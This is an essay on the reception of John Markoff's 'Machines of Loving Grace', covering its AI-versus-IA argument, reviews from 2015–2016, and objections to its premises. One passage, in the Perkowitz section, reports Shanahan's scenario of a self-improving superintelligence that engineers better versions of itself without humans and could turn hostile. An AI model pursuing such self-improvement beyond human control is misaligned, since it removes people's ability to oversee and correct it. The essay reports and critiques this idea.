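# Reception and criticism of John Markoff's "Machines of Loving Grace"

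## What the book argues

*Machines of Loving Grace: The Quest for Common Ground Between Humans and Robots* is a history of computing and robotics by John Markoff, who had reported on technology for the New York Times since 1988 and was on the team that won the paper a Pulitzer Prize in 2013. Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published it on 25 August 2015. The book is about a disagreement among computer scientists over whether to build machines that do what people do or machines that help people do it better. Markoff thinks this disagreement has shaped the industry since the 1960s, and that the engineers who build robots and software assistants have to take a side whether they notice or not.

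The title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", in which mammals and computers live in harmony and people, freed from work, return to nature. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan was sincere. Markoff told the computer scientist Janet Davis in *Rise of the Robots* that he hears "a note of irony" in the poem, and he credits his editor with recognising the phrase as the obvious title. On PBS NewsHour he said he might have put a question mark after it. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave an essay the same title in 2024. Markoff uses "robots" in the subtitle loosely, to include software such as Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as well as machines that walk around.

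### Two laboratories near Stanford

Markoff first saw the pattern while writing *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), his book on the counterculture and the personal computer. He told the psychologist David Van Nuys, in *The Social and Psychological Impact of AI and Robotics*, that two computing laboratories opened on either side of Stanford University in the early 1960s and that their founders had nearly opposite goals.

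John McCarthy, who had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, came to Stanford in 1962, where he founded and ran the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His goal, as Markoff put it in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024), was a machine that could replicate all of a person's physical and mental capabilities, and he thought he could have one working within ten years.

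Douglas Engelbart ran the other, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a think tank with close ties to the military. He considered the mouse, his best-known invention, just a gadget, as Markoff explained in *The Transhuman Condition*, an excerpt from the book that Harper's Magazine ran in August 2015. In a 1962 report, Engelbart defined "augmenting human intellect" as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". This meant understanding problems more quickly, finding better solutions, and sometimes solving problems that had seemed insoluble. He wanted to improve people together with their language, tools, methods and training. His own researchers would be the first to use each new tool, and it would help them get better at making the next one, a process he called bootstrapping. By 1968 his group could demonstrate a working system with hyperlinks and shared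 documents.

Markoff takes his two terms from these laboratories. He uses *artificial intelligence* (AI) to mean building machines that do what people do and so can replace them, and *intelligence augmentation* (IA) to mean building machines that extend what a person can do while the person stays in charge. This sense of "AI" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any software that learns or reasons. Markoff also uses the everyday sense, sometimes alongside his own. In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), for example, he guessed that half of the AI field wants to use AI technologies "in an IA format". The Pentagon funded both laboratories, so their funding source does not explain why they took different approaches.

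### The four premises

The book proceeds by stories about people, and it has a great many of them. Markoff had planned to follow just two designers, one for each side, until one of them stopped cooperating well into the project. He then used a crowd of shorter portraits to carry the idea. Taken out of the stories, the argument rests on four premises:

1. There were two rival traditions in computing, one that set out to replace people and one that set out to assist them.
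2. A given technology belongs to one tradition or the other.
3. AI, in the narrow sense, displaces people, and IA does not.
4. Designers decide which of the two we get.

The book concludes that designers should keep people in the systems they build, since that decision is theirs. According to the publisher's description, which the bookseller Powell's reprints, "we must decide to design ourselves into our future" or risk having no place in it.

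### Two communities that rarely speak

To support premise 1, Markoff relies on how the two camps treated each other. When Engelbart went to MIT to show his system, Marvin Minsky, who had founded the AI laboratory there with McCarthy, complained that Engelbart was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. In another story, which the writer Kevin Kelly retold in 1994 as a reputed exchange, Minsky announces that his side will make machines intelligent and even conscious, and Engelbart asks what he is going to do for the people.

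Engelbart's side grew into the academic field of human-computer interaction, whose researchers study how people use machines and start their designs from the human user. AI developed separately, and the two disciplines "rarely speak to one another", a line from the book that the Kirkus Reviews critic quoted. Markoff grants that they differ partly in technique, but he is interested in their ethical difference over how machines and people should relate to each other. He finds that AI researchers have mostly not worried about keeping a role for individual humans in what they build.

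Markoff traces the ethical quarrel to before either laboratory existed, starting with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Around 1950, Wiener saw that software-controlled machines could put people out of work, and he wrote to American union leaders to warn them. McCarthy could not stand Wiener. According to Markoff's account in Robohub, McCarthy said he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" to set his own ideas apart from Wiener's.

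### Sorting the machines

Markoff sorts Silicon Valley's products by whether they augment people or replace them. His clearest examples of each come from Google. Its original search algorithm, PageRank, ranked results by pooling the judgements people had already made about which web pages were valuable. Markoff suggests that it may be the most powerful example of human augmentation in history, because the person searching benefits from everybody else's judgement and still does the choosing. He calls Google's driverless car "a pure AI" because a machine entirely takes over the driver's intelligence and agency. In his view, Google has swung back and forth between the two approaches.

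Markoff classifies finished systems by the role they leave for a person, much more than by the technique inside. He traces Siri, whose name is a nod to SRI, back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that AI researchers at SRI built in the 1960s to plan its own actions. Despite this AI ancestry, he counts Siri as augmentation because it answers a request and lets the user get on with the day. He treats surgical robots the same way, because the surgeon's hands still guide the instruments and the machine lets the surgeon see and reach places inside the body that would otherwise need a larger cut.

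Markoff uses self-driving cars to contrast Google's decision to take the human out of the loop with Toyota's decision to keep the human in it. In 2014 Google began lending its experimental cars to employees for their commutes. The cars drove themselves until they met something they could not handle, then passed control back to the person at the wheel. Onboard instruments showed that some of these people were distracted and some were asleep. Google concluded that it could not solve this "hand-off problem", as Markoff told the journalist Todd Bishop in 2015, and it built a small, slow car with no steering wheel or pedals. Toyota put $50 million into research at Stanford and MIT on a car that a human would drive, with software as a "guardian angel" that would step in when the driver made a mistake. Markoff thought Toyota's plan was much more realistic.

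### What happens to the people

The displacement in premise 3 is easiest to see in a grocery warehouse that Markoff visited in upstate New York. In NPR's *How Close Are We Really To A Robot-Run Society?*, he described two systems running there side by side. In one half, workers on forklifts rushed to collect cases as a central computer gave them orders through headphones. In the other half, which had no workers, small carts fetched each case and delivered it to a machine that stacked and wrapped the pallets. White-collar work could be automated too. From 2010, Markoff had been reporting on software that read legal documents better than the $35-an-hour paralegals and $400-an-hour attorneys who had done the job before.

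That legal software also illustrates the problem Markoff says he wrote the book to solve. It lets the lawyer in charge of a case get through a huge number of documents alone, but it replaces the people who used to read them. Markoff calls this a paradox. He told Van Nuys that "even when you augment human intelligence, you potentially displace humans as well", and added that he did not claim to have an answer. In 2024 he said more bluntly that augmentation, too, points to a world that needs fewer people. So he does not hold premise 3 without qualification. IA aims to keep the person whom AI, in the narrow sense, aims to do without, but keeping one person may still put another out of work.

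The book's argument does not depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. Markoff had started out expecting one, but by 2015 he had read a good deal of economics and told Bishop that "nobody has a clue" whether there would be more jobs or fewer. A conversation with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, helped change his mind. Kahneman pointed out that China's workforce was about to shrink and that the robots might arrive just in time.

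### The designer's choice

Markoff argues that the same technology can extend people or displace them, and that the people who design it determine which it does. This is premise 4, and he repeats it in nearly every interview. He is arguing against a belief he finds all over Silicon Valley, that machines evolve by themselves and engineers merely keep the process going. "The machines are not designing themselves," he told Bishop, and he did not expect them to in his lifetime. He said that a hammer with a couple of billion transistors in it is still a hammer, with the qualities its makers gave it. Designers can build people into a system or out of it, and some make that decision without realizing it.

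Engineers' values then matter a lot, and Markoff was struck by where they come from. Several well-known AI researchers and roboticists, including Rodney Brooks and Jerry Kaplan, went into the field because they had seen *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wanted to build HAL, its talking computer. The Siri designers Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber took their inspiration from *Knowledge Navigator*, a 1980s Apple film in which a software assistant helps a forgetful professor through the day.

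Markoff says he was especially interested in people who switched from AI to IA. Boing Boing's *Artificial Intelligence, considered* (2015) describes Gruber as one of them. Bill Duvall, a programmer who left the Shakey project for Engelbart's group, was among the first. The most important is Terry Winograd. As a graduate student at MIT in the late 1960s, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English orders about a small world of coloured blocks, carried them out, and answered questions about what it had done. Minsky cited it as evidence that the problem of AI would soon be solved. Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and later joined a series of informal lunches in Berkeley with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both severe critics of AI. He came away persuaded that understanding depends on living in the world, which a program that manipulates symbols does not do. In 1986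 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, published a book arguing that nobody can build a machine that exhibits intelligent behaviour.

Markoff calls Terry Winograd "the first high-profile deserter from the world of AI", a phrase quoted in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017). Winograd went on to found Stanford's graduate programme in human-computer interaction. He advised Larry Page there and suggested that Page work on web search, which is Markoff's best example of augmentation.

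Markoff argues that keeping people involved in automated work can improve it. Toyota had been moving towards fully automated assembly lines but began putting workers back, because a line with nobody on it may be very reliable but never improves, whereas skilled workers notice what could go better. In other settings, his reason for keeping people involved is responsibility. A single mission of the Predator, an American military drone, may involve 150 people or more, some of them lawyers who oversee decisions to kill. Markoff contrasts this with an anti-ship missile then in development. A human would pick the target, but the missile would fly its last 300 miles out of contact and use AI software to find the ship. He called that a slippery slope. In *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff* (RVZ, 2016), he endorsed the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that designers who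 leave the human out of the loop risk abdicating their ethical responsibility. He concedes that cost and profit often favour leaving people out.

### Slaves, masters or partners

Markoff most often quotes the version of the design-choice claim made by Alan Kay, the computer scientist who sketched a forerunner of the laptop in the early 1970s. When the two discussed machines that hold conversations, Kay referred Markoff to a passage about the master and the slave in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Markoff takes the passage to mean that slavery dehumanises the master as much as the slave. Kay applied this to computers, arguing that because people increasingly treat machines as if they were human, the way they relate to a machine will affect them, whatever the machine is. He said engineers decide, through their designs, whether these systems become our slaves, our masters or, ideally, our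 partners.

Siri's designers wanted it to complete tasks in short exchanges, and Markoff regards it as a partner and a good piece of design. By contrast, Microsoft's Xiaoice, a chatbot for the Chinese market, offered conversation for its own sake. In 2015 it had 20 million users, a quarter of whom had typed "I love you" to it.

In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, Markoff (2015) argued that making machines our slaves is not a safe way to avoid having them as masters. He gave the example of the Romans, who let their Greek slaves do their thinking for them, and soon those in power could not think independently. He saw a small modern version in drivers who rely on satellite navigation and lose some of their ability to find their own way. He wanted designers to aim for a machine that was something like a musical accompanist.

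## How reviewers judged the book in 2015 and 2016

Most reviewers liked *Machines of Loving Grace* as a history but had doubts about its argument. Trade magazines, which review books early so that shops and libraries can decide what to order, reviewed it first, in June 2015. Newspapers, magazines and blogs followed from late August. Several of them reviewed it alongside some of the year's many other new books on automation.

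### A history told through people

Reviewers most praised Markoff's decision to tell the history of the technology through the people who built it. The Economist reviewed the book together with Pedro Domingos' *The Master Algorithm* and *Humans Need Not Apply* by Jerry Kaplan, who also appears in Markoff's book. In the review's opening paragraphs, which the blog Afflictor reprinted, The Economist treated all three as replies to a run of books claiming that algorithms were about to wipe out white-collar work. It approved of Markoff's attention to personalities because technology depends on its creators' values, and it called his chapter on the history of AI "superb". Both judgments come from the publisher's page of praise, which the bookshop Nightbird Books carries.

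The reviewer for Inside Higher Ed gave the most careful reason for liking this approach. The reviewer thought that stories about technological change usually go wrong by crediting everything to one great person, as in most accounts of Steve Jobs, or by treating progress as something that simply arrives, as in a lot of talk about Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Markoff avoids both mistakes by showing small groups of people making choices together, inside particular companies and cultures and under particular economic pressures. The reviewer also applied the AI–IA division to education, where some developers of learning technology want scale, which involves replacing teachers, and others want to strengthen the relationship between teacher and student.

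This is a generous reading of the design-choice claim, since Markoff's own wording is more individualist. Frank Tobe, the publisher of The Robot Report, quoted him in Robohub's *New book by John Markoff explores common ground between humans and robots* (2015) as writing that the engineers designing our future "are each -individually – making choices". Tobe called Markoff a good storyteller but found the book slow on the early decades. He thought it picked up as it got closer to the present and to episodes such as Andy Rubin's tour of the country to buy robotics companies for Google.

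Paste gave the book 7.9 out of 10. Its reviewer enjoyed the slow build and the interviews, especially those with the "reasonable humans" who calm the discussion. One of them, the Google consultant Brad Templeton, says a robot will be truly autonomous when you tell it to go to work and it goes to the beach instead.

Paula Novash, in the Washington Independent Review of Books on 15 September 2015, called the book compelling and comprehensive. She quoted an engineer who, when Markoff asked about the effect of automation on people, told him "You can't think about that". Novash concluded that engineers and the rest of society most definitely should, and soon. She mistakenly placed the IA researchers in McCarthy's Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, but they were Engelbart's group at SRI. The mistake is easy to make because the AI researchers who built Shakey also worked at SRI. The two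 traditions shared an employer for a while, so they were a bit less clearly divided between two opposed laboratories than most reviewers suggested.

Most reviewers accepted Markoff's account of a rivalry between Engelbart and McCarthy without question. The podcaster who interviewed him for Boing Boing welcomed this "strong and easily understood conflict" as a way to make sense of a complicated subject. One of the few to hesitate was a Goodreads reviewer, who wrote in September 2015 that they had never heard of the feud and so could not vouch for it.

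### Too many names

The same approach drew most of the complaints. Kirkus Reviews, a trade magazine, posted an unsigned review on 2 June 2015. Its critic found the book well researched but heavy with jargon and "too biographically focused on individual innovators", and thought Markoff had used the method better in *What the Dormouse Said*. The lukewarm verdict was that the book should appeal, despite its flaws, as an earnest attempt to work out where the technology was heading.

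Mal Warwick gave the book three stars on his site, Mal Warwick on Books. He counted "scores if not hundreds of players" and thought Markoff's encyclopedic knowledge of the industry got in the way of clarity. He would have preferred a book about a few central figures, and suggested Engelbart and McCarthy first, then people such as Norbert Wiener and Andy Rubin. Markoff had abandoned a similar plan for a book about two designers, and the large cast Warwick disliked was partly a result of that change.

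The repair also seems to have left the structure loose. *Machines of Loving Grace by John Markoff* (2016), a four-star review posted on the blog 1book42day on 22 January, describes the book as a collection of mini-histories that cover the same years repeatedly, across chapters and sometimes within one. The Goodreads reader who had not heard of the feud found the first several chapters redundant, because they reminded readers who someone was only a few pages after introducing them. To this reader, parts of the book felt assembled from Markoff's earlier work, and one editor reading it from end to end would have caught many of the repeats.

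The 1book42day blogger had worked in Silicon Valley and known many of its "technology saints", as the review calls them. The blogger enjoyed the memories the book brought back, but found Markoff entranced by the companies' mythology and his anecdotes "worshipful". The blogger also thought the book shared the Valley's lack of perspective, making every product and entrepreneur seem equally important. The book treats Siri as the pinnacle of technology, but the blogger expected everybody to have forgotten Siri within a few years. The charge of hero-worship deserves some weight because the blogger was there, though Markoff reports plenty of failures, and Inside Higher Ed counted his attention to them as a strength.

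Other readers had wanted a different book. One wrote on Goodreads in October 2015 that 90% of it was about the people and 10% about the technology, with no detail on how any of it worked. Another, who had spent many years in IT, suspected Markoff of using fear of a robot takeover to sell what was at bottom a history of AI researchers. The site's figures, which include ratings from later years, come out as mild approval:

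| Stars | Ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 135 |
| 4 | 231 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 1 | 12 |

The book's 627 ratings average about 3.7. Very few raters hated it, and more gave it three stars than five.

### Which side was Markoff on?

Reviewers disagreed about what the book was arguing for. *Man and Machine*, Metro Silicon Valley's preview of a talk Markoff gave at Kepler's Books on 17 September 2015, said that he "doesn't take sides" and wants the two camps to stop arguing and work together. Tobe read the book as a plea for engineers to favour IA. Warwick summed up Markoff's conclusion in one word, "Ambiguous". Kirkus Reviews found the overall argument clear, but described it as the claim that a synthesis was under way between future AI developments and the technology people already use, a reading the other reviewers did not share. In 2017, Obsidian Rook's *GRACE_MACHINES* still asked whether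 Markoff was reporting, celebrating or arguing.

Tobe's reading best fits what Markoff said in interviews, where he clearly wanted designers to keep people in their systems. But Markoff is partly responsible for the confusion. He writes as a reporter and treats both camps sympathetically. He also concedes that augmentation can put people out of work, so a reader worried mostly about jobs can finish the book without knowing which camp would help.

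### The complaint about jobs

Both trade magazines thought Markoff had paid too little attention to the question of jobs. Kirkus Reviews said that he "acknowledges but doesn't fully explore the likelihood of profound job losses", and cited his own remark that warehouses without workers were clearly on the horizon. An unsigned review in Publishers Weekly on 8 June 2015 was harsher. It called the book a "conflicted examination" of the robot takeover, though it found the history detailed and engrossing. Markoff hoped that the decisions of engineers and scientists would give us automation we can live with. The reviewer wrote that this hope "can seem muddled and evasive", because the advances in the book are clearly meant to eliminate human labour and little thought has gone into the social consequences.

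Other critics were less bothered. Inside Higher Ed noted without complaint that Markoff doesn't predict how jobless the future will be. Warwick found some reassurance in the book's figures, including a 21% rise in the American workforce between 1990 and 2010, when the microprocessor and the internet matured. Paste's reviewer thought the most important part of the book was its discussion of how automation might affect shops, hospitals and delivery services.

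Markoff could fairly answer that he had looked into the economics and found that nobody knew. That answers Kirkus Reviews better than Publishers Weekly, whose objection doesn't depend on a forecast. If engineers are already building machines to do without workers, their having a choice is comforting only if they are likely to choose differently. Markoff's own interviews, including the one in which an engineer building the next generation of robots told him "You can't think about that", give some reason to doubt that they will.

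### What the publisher quoted

The publisher's excerpt of the Publishers Weekly review, which both Nightbird Books and Powell's carry, omits this criticism, including the words "muddled and evasive". It begins with "A detailed, engrossing history of robotics" and, after an ellipsis, ends with the reviewer's closing sentence, that this "revealing look" at technological and economic change "will unsettle anyone who has a job to lose". The cut changes the meaning of that sentence. In the full review, it follows a complaint that Markoff's optimism isn't convincing, so the reader with a job to lose has good reason to feel unsettled, but in the excerpt it sounds like a recommendation for a gripping read.

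Verdicts that come only from the publisher's page call for caution. The New Scientist quotation is the warmest. It describes the book as "Neither alarmist nor affirmative", finds in it urgent and compelling calls to embed our values in the systems we design, and tells people to read it before welcoming their robotic overlords. The publisher has put square brackets around the title, the "s" of "contain[s]" and "this" in "read [this] book". New Scientist was evidently praising more than one book, and the publisher changed its plurals to singulars. The Nature quotation, from a joint review by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, mostly describes what the book is about.

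The other notices are too short to be informative. The San Francisco Chronicle said Markoff "did his homework and capably tackles interesting things", which is faint praise for a line the publisher chose to quote. The San Jose Mercury News comment consists of three adjectives. Library Journal recommended the book to readers who like history with some personality. The New York Times, Markoff's own employer, called it a "thoughtful analysis" in Paperback Row, its column of short notices on new paperbacks.

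The same page has endorsements from well-known people in technology. Unlike reviews, these are lines that publishers request to help sell a book, and nobody expects them to mention faults. Tony Fadell, the chief executive of Nest, said that Markoff had hit on one of the central questions in technology. George Dyson, a historian of computing, called the book the first comprehensive study to place robots in the context of intelligence supplied from the cloud. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared it to an espionage thriller with humanity's future at stake. His comparison is useful mainly as a clue to the disappointment on Goodreads, because someone who bought the book to read about the fate of humanity would have found a great deal about who worked at which laboratory.

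### Perkowitz on whether to panic

The longest and most thoughtful review, *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016), is about the fate of humanity. Sidney Perkowitz, an emeritus professor of physics at Emory University, published the essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books on 18 February 2016. He begins with warnings from Elon Musk, who had said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking, who had said that it could end the human race. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, replied that losing control of the technology "isn't going to happen". Perkowitz asks whether we should panic, and looks for an answer in Markoff's book and in *The Technological Singularity* by Murray Shanahan, who researches AI and robotics at Imperial College London.

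The singularity is the supposed moment when machines start improving themselves and human affairs as we know them end. Shanahan describes a way to reach it by copying the brain. If physical processes in the brain determine what people do, a machine that copies those processes should behave as people do. A human brain has about 80 billion neurons, too many to copy yet. A mouse brain has about 70 million, which Shanahan says existing computers could simulate, though someone would still have to map them. He expects an artificial mouse brain to spur progress towards a human-level machine, which would need many more neurons and extra parts for abilities such as language.

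From there, Shanahan thinks superintelligence would follow almost inevitably. A digital mind does not eat or sleep, its signals take nanoseconds rather than the milliseconds ours take, and it can expand and reproduce itself. Once it begins to engineer better versions of itself, ordinary humans are no longer involved. Whether the result would be friendly depends on how people build it and on its reward function, the measure of success that guides its behavior. Shanahan thinks the chance of a monstrous superintelligence is slim, but that the stakes are too high to ignore it.

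Perkowitz accepts that copying a brain might reproduce its behaviour, but points out that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness. He notes that Shanahan's argument relies on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, and finds little in the book to suggest that superintelligence will arrive in our lifetime.

The singularity plays only a small part in Markoff's book, which Perkowitz uses to bring the discussion back to machines that exist. The first signs of progress he takes from it are modest machines from around 1999, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog Aibo, neither as clever as a toddler. The harm already under way is economic, as automation moves from the factory floor into offices. Perkowitz himself infers from the AI–IA division that digital intelligences are less likely to end up dominating us, because designers can choose to enhance people rather than replace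 them.

Perkowitz supports this with two of Markoff's cases, self-driving cars and care for the old. Markoff found it nerve-racking to trust a self-driving car at 60 miles per hour. At a four-way stop, human drivers glance at one another to settle who goes first, whereas separate AI systems would need an extra layer of communication to coordinate. Perkowitz suggests that perhaps we should leave people in the driver's seat and give them better sensors and software. Some people propose robots to make up for the shortage of human carers, but Perkowitz doubts that a machine simulating compassion could feel what people want their carers to feel. Markoff calls the prospect "disturbing" and would use IA to help human carers do more.

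Both cases are decent reasons to prefer IA in cars and nursing homes, but they give much less support to the claim about domination. Shanahan's feedback loop needs only one group to build a machine that can improve itself, so it would start even if every other laboratory chose augmentation. Afflictor made a similar point about the Economist review. It argued that if the United States banned robots and China prospered by using them, the United States would have to use them too, and that a technology is only ever stopped by people not knowing how to build it. That last claim is too strong, since governments do restrict things that people know how to make, but competition is a real difficulty for anyone who relies on designers to show restraint.

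Perkowitz ends by saying that there is no need to panic yet and that people are still in charge of their machines. He thinks we alone will be to blame if things turn out badly.

*Do we still matter?* (2016), posted on the blog Happening Here on 5 April, took up the problem of who "we" are. The blogger liked the human stories and concluded from them that people make these machines, so what the machines come to mean will be "essentially political". The blogger expected employers to replace workers with robots wherever that increases profit, and armies to replace soldiers when they can. The blogger thought Markoff imagines individual genius engineers making the choices, but argued that other people in society will want a say too.

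## Objections to dividing computing into AI and IA

Most early reviewers took the AI–IA division for granted. Objections came from a few bloggers, some historians of computing and, quite often, Markoff himself. Some of these objections weaken the book's four premises much more than others.

### Two groups on one corridor

Bill Duvall's career is slightly awkward for Premise 1, which holds that computing had two rival traditions, because he worked in both. SRI first put him on the AI team building the robot Shakey. Markoff describes Shakey as a disappointment that stood motionless for minutes while it planned its next move, and often broke down or drained its batteries soon after starting. Duvall then moved down the hall to Engelbart's IA group. On 29 October 1969, he connected the group's system to a computer in Los Angeles, making the first link over the network that became the Internet.

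Shakey and Engelbart's project were housed at the same institute and funded by the Pentagon, and a programmer could move between them without leaving the building. This doesn't refute Markoff, since rivals often compete for money from the same funder, and Minsky's complaint about Engelbart was about money. But Duvall seems to have left Shakey because it worked badly, and nothing in the story suggests that he objected to replacing people.

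J. C. R. Licklider is harder to place in either AI or IA. He was a psychologist who in 1962 took charge of the Pentagon office that funded much of the early AI research. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) had described a partnership as close as the one between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. In 1957 he had logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as the hours he spent plotting graphs that took seconds to read.

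Licklider expected computers to assist people first and replace them later, and he thought a person could look forward to both. His idea of symbiosis sounds like IA, and Markoff uses the phrase "man-machine symbiosis" for Engelbart's side, but Licklider called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm". He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he was willing to concede dominance to them in the distant future. He expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main advances together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much military thinking alone until 1980, so he allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also counted himself among AI's supporters when he referred to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence".

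*AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) also supports Markoff. Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher, had worked on human-computer interaction (HCI) inside several AI groups and was puzzled that the two fields interacted so little. According to his history, AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while HCI researchers improved applications that were about to come into wide use. The fields also competed for money and students. HCI did well during the "AI winters", when funders lost patience with AI, and struggled when AI was in favour. In the 1980s the research consortium MCC turned down some HCI projects because they did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

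Grudin disagrees with Markoff about why AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) developed separately. Mathematicians founded AI, which needed expensive machines and depended on governments that could wait for results. HCI drew on psychology and worked with companies that wanted products soon, for customers who could choose whether to use them. If practical differences like these kept the fields apart, cheaper computers should have brought them together, and in 2009 Grudin reported that they were converging. In 2015, Markoff still described researchers in the two fields as rarely speaking to each other. Cheaper computers would not settle an ethical quarrel, so the convergence Grudin reported is some evidence against Markoff's ethical explanation.

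Grudin also says that Licklider was unconvinced by the AI vision he funded. Licklider's own essay, however, suggests that he was less sure about when that vision would be achieved than about whether it would be.

Lieberman (2009) argued that both fields want to make interfaces more effective and disagree only about how, though this is hard to reconcile with what AI's founders said they were building. Winograd (2006), in *Shifting viewpoints*, found a deeper contrast within both communities, between a "rationalistic" approach and one centred on design. His emphasis on a different division matters because Markoff treats him as the leading defector from AI to IA. Markoff himself told Robohub that several well-known AI researchers, including Eric Horvitz and the Siri designers Cheyer and Gruber, regard Engelbart as their hero.

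AI and IA researchers certainly formed two communities, which had different aims and long ignored each other. The evidence that ethics kept them apart is much weaker, and rests largely on the examples of Wiener and Winograd and on anecdotes about Minsky.

### Which side is cruise control on?

Premise 2 assigns each technology to one of the two traditions, but whether a machine assists or replaces someone depends on which task one considers and whose task it was. The 1book42day review counts cruise control, anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance as IA, and the driverless car as AI in the narrow sense. Cruise control, however, takes over the work of the driver's right foot. A collision-avoidance system that brakes by itself does so because the driver has not braked, so it replaces the driver at the most dangerous moment of the journey. Toyota's "guardian angel" would work the same way. Each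 of these devices replaces the driver at one task while helping with the larger job of getting somewhere. The driverless car takes over the remaining tasks, but a passenger still picks the destination.

Licklider wrote in 1960 that any system is meant to help somebody outside it, but that the operator inside may be worse off. In some large control systems, he noted, operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". The forklift drivers in the grocery warehouse Markoff describes, who followed a computer's instructions, were in much the same position. Both systems had a human in the loop, but it would be odd to call either one augmentation.

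Speech recognition is also hard to classify as only AI or IA. Perkowitz's examples of it are asking Siri a question and calling a bank for an account balance, and he counts Siri as IA. The bank's system helps the caller too, but it also does the job of the clerk who used to read out balances. Markoff expected much more of this, and told Bishop that telephone work such as technical support and sales was one of the first areas where talking machines would spread quickly.

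Sorting products by technique doesn't separate AI from IA either. Inside Higher Ed classed the phone as IA, but phone maps rely on methods developed by the team behind the AI robot Shakey, including A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path between two places. According to the 1book42day review, AI researchers proudly say that their work drove IA's successes.

Markoff anticipates the objection in a passage of the book that a reader quoted on Goodreads. He grants that it is easy to call AI and IA "simply two sides of the same coin", but argues that designing technology to benefit humans is still fundamentally different from designing it "as an end in itself". This moves the division from machines to the purposes of the people who make them. It requires giving up premise 2 as it stands, but it is a better position. Two designers can start from the same speech software and make different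 decisions about who has the final say, and those decisions will show in the product.

Benefiting people is different from assisting them. Google's engineers could say that a car that never falls asleep benefits everybody on the road, including the driver it replaces. They would be replacing a person for the sake of people, and Markoff's answer doesn't account for that. He treats whether a designer cares about people and whether the design leaves them something to do as the same question.

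### One person doing the work of ten

The sharpest attack on premise 3, that AI in the narrow sense displaces people and IA does not, came from a reviewer named Miles, who posted on Goodreads and the blog words&dirt on 26 September 2015. Miles called the usefulness of the division "dubious", because a breakthrough in AI could create a whole new job market and a breakthrough in IA could let one person do the work of ten. Miles thought Markoff was counting on augmentation to save workers, even though companies had spent decades getting more out of each employee so that they could employ fewer.

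Markoff had already admitted that augmentation can displace people, so the complaint is that he did not work out the consequences, much as Publishers Weekly had said about his treatment of labour in general. For example, a hypothetical office has ten clerks who each handle 100 cases a month. It buys a tool that lets each of them handle 200. The clerks still decide every case, so the tool is clearly IA.

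| Cases a month | Clerks needed before | Clerks needed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 15 |

If the office still gets 1,000 cases, five clerks lose their jobs. If faster service attracts 2,000 cases, all ten stay. If it attracts 3,000, the office hires five more. In general, if each clerk's output rises by a factor of *p* and the number of cases by a factor of *d*, the number of clerks is multiplied by *d*/*p*.

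Suppose the office instead buys a machine that settles half of all cases by itself and leaves the rest to clerks working at their old speed. For the cases it settles, this is AI in the narrow sense. At 1,000 cases a month, five clerks can handle the 500 that reach them. At 2,000 cases the office needs ten clerks and at 3,000 it needs fifteen, the same numbers as with the tool. The label makes a difference to employment only if the machine settles every case, because then the office needs no clerks however much demand grows.

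Miles was right that IA does not protect jobs, but too quick to conclude that when one person can do more, "fewer humans are necessary". That follows only if demand grows more slowly than output per worker. Ken Goldberg made this criticism of Martin Ford in a *Nature* review of Ford's *Rise of the Robots* and Markoff's book. He called the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the Luddite fallacy.

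Markoff made a similar argument about Kodak. Books on automation often contrasted the company's 140,000 workers with the 13 programmers who created Instagram. Markoff told Bishop that Kodak's own bad strategy had ruined it, since its competitor Fuji survived the same change, and that the mature Internet on which Instagram depended had probably created more than 2.5 million jobs. This is a reasonable point about the whole economy, but jobs created elsewhere did not necessarily help people who had worked at Kodak. Demand also does not always grow when work becomes cheaper. A lawsuit has a limited number of documents, so the paralegals who used to read them can keep their jobs only if cheaper reading leads to more or bigger lawsuits.

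In the office that uses the tool, a person decides every case, while in the other office half the applicants never get a human decision. The headcount does not show this difference. The AI–IA division is a poor guide to how many people will have work, but it can still show who is responsible for the result.

### What the closing pages concede

Premise 4 is that designers decide whether machines replace people or assist them. In the book's closing pages (342–343), Markoff writes that the outcome is "more a consequence of the particular economic system" than of anything inherent in the technologies. He adds that in a capitalist economy, if AI becomes able to replace new kinds of white-collar workers, it will inevitably be used to do so. Miles quoted the passage at length and objected that it contradicts the division between AI and IA in the rest of the book.

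If nothing inherent in a technology determines whether it replaces people, the driverless car cannot be "a pure AI". This objection threatens the premise that technologies themselves can be sorted into AI and IA. It does not affect the premise that computing has two rival traditions, since those could exist under any economic system.

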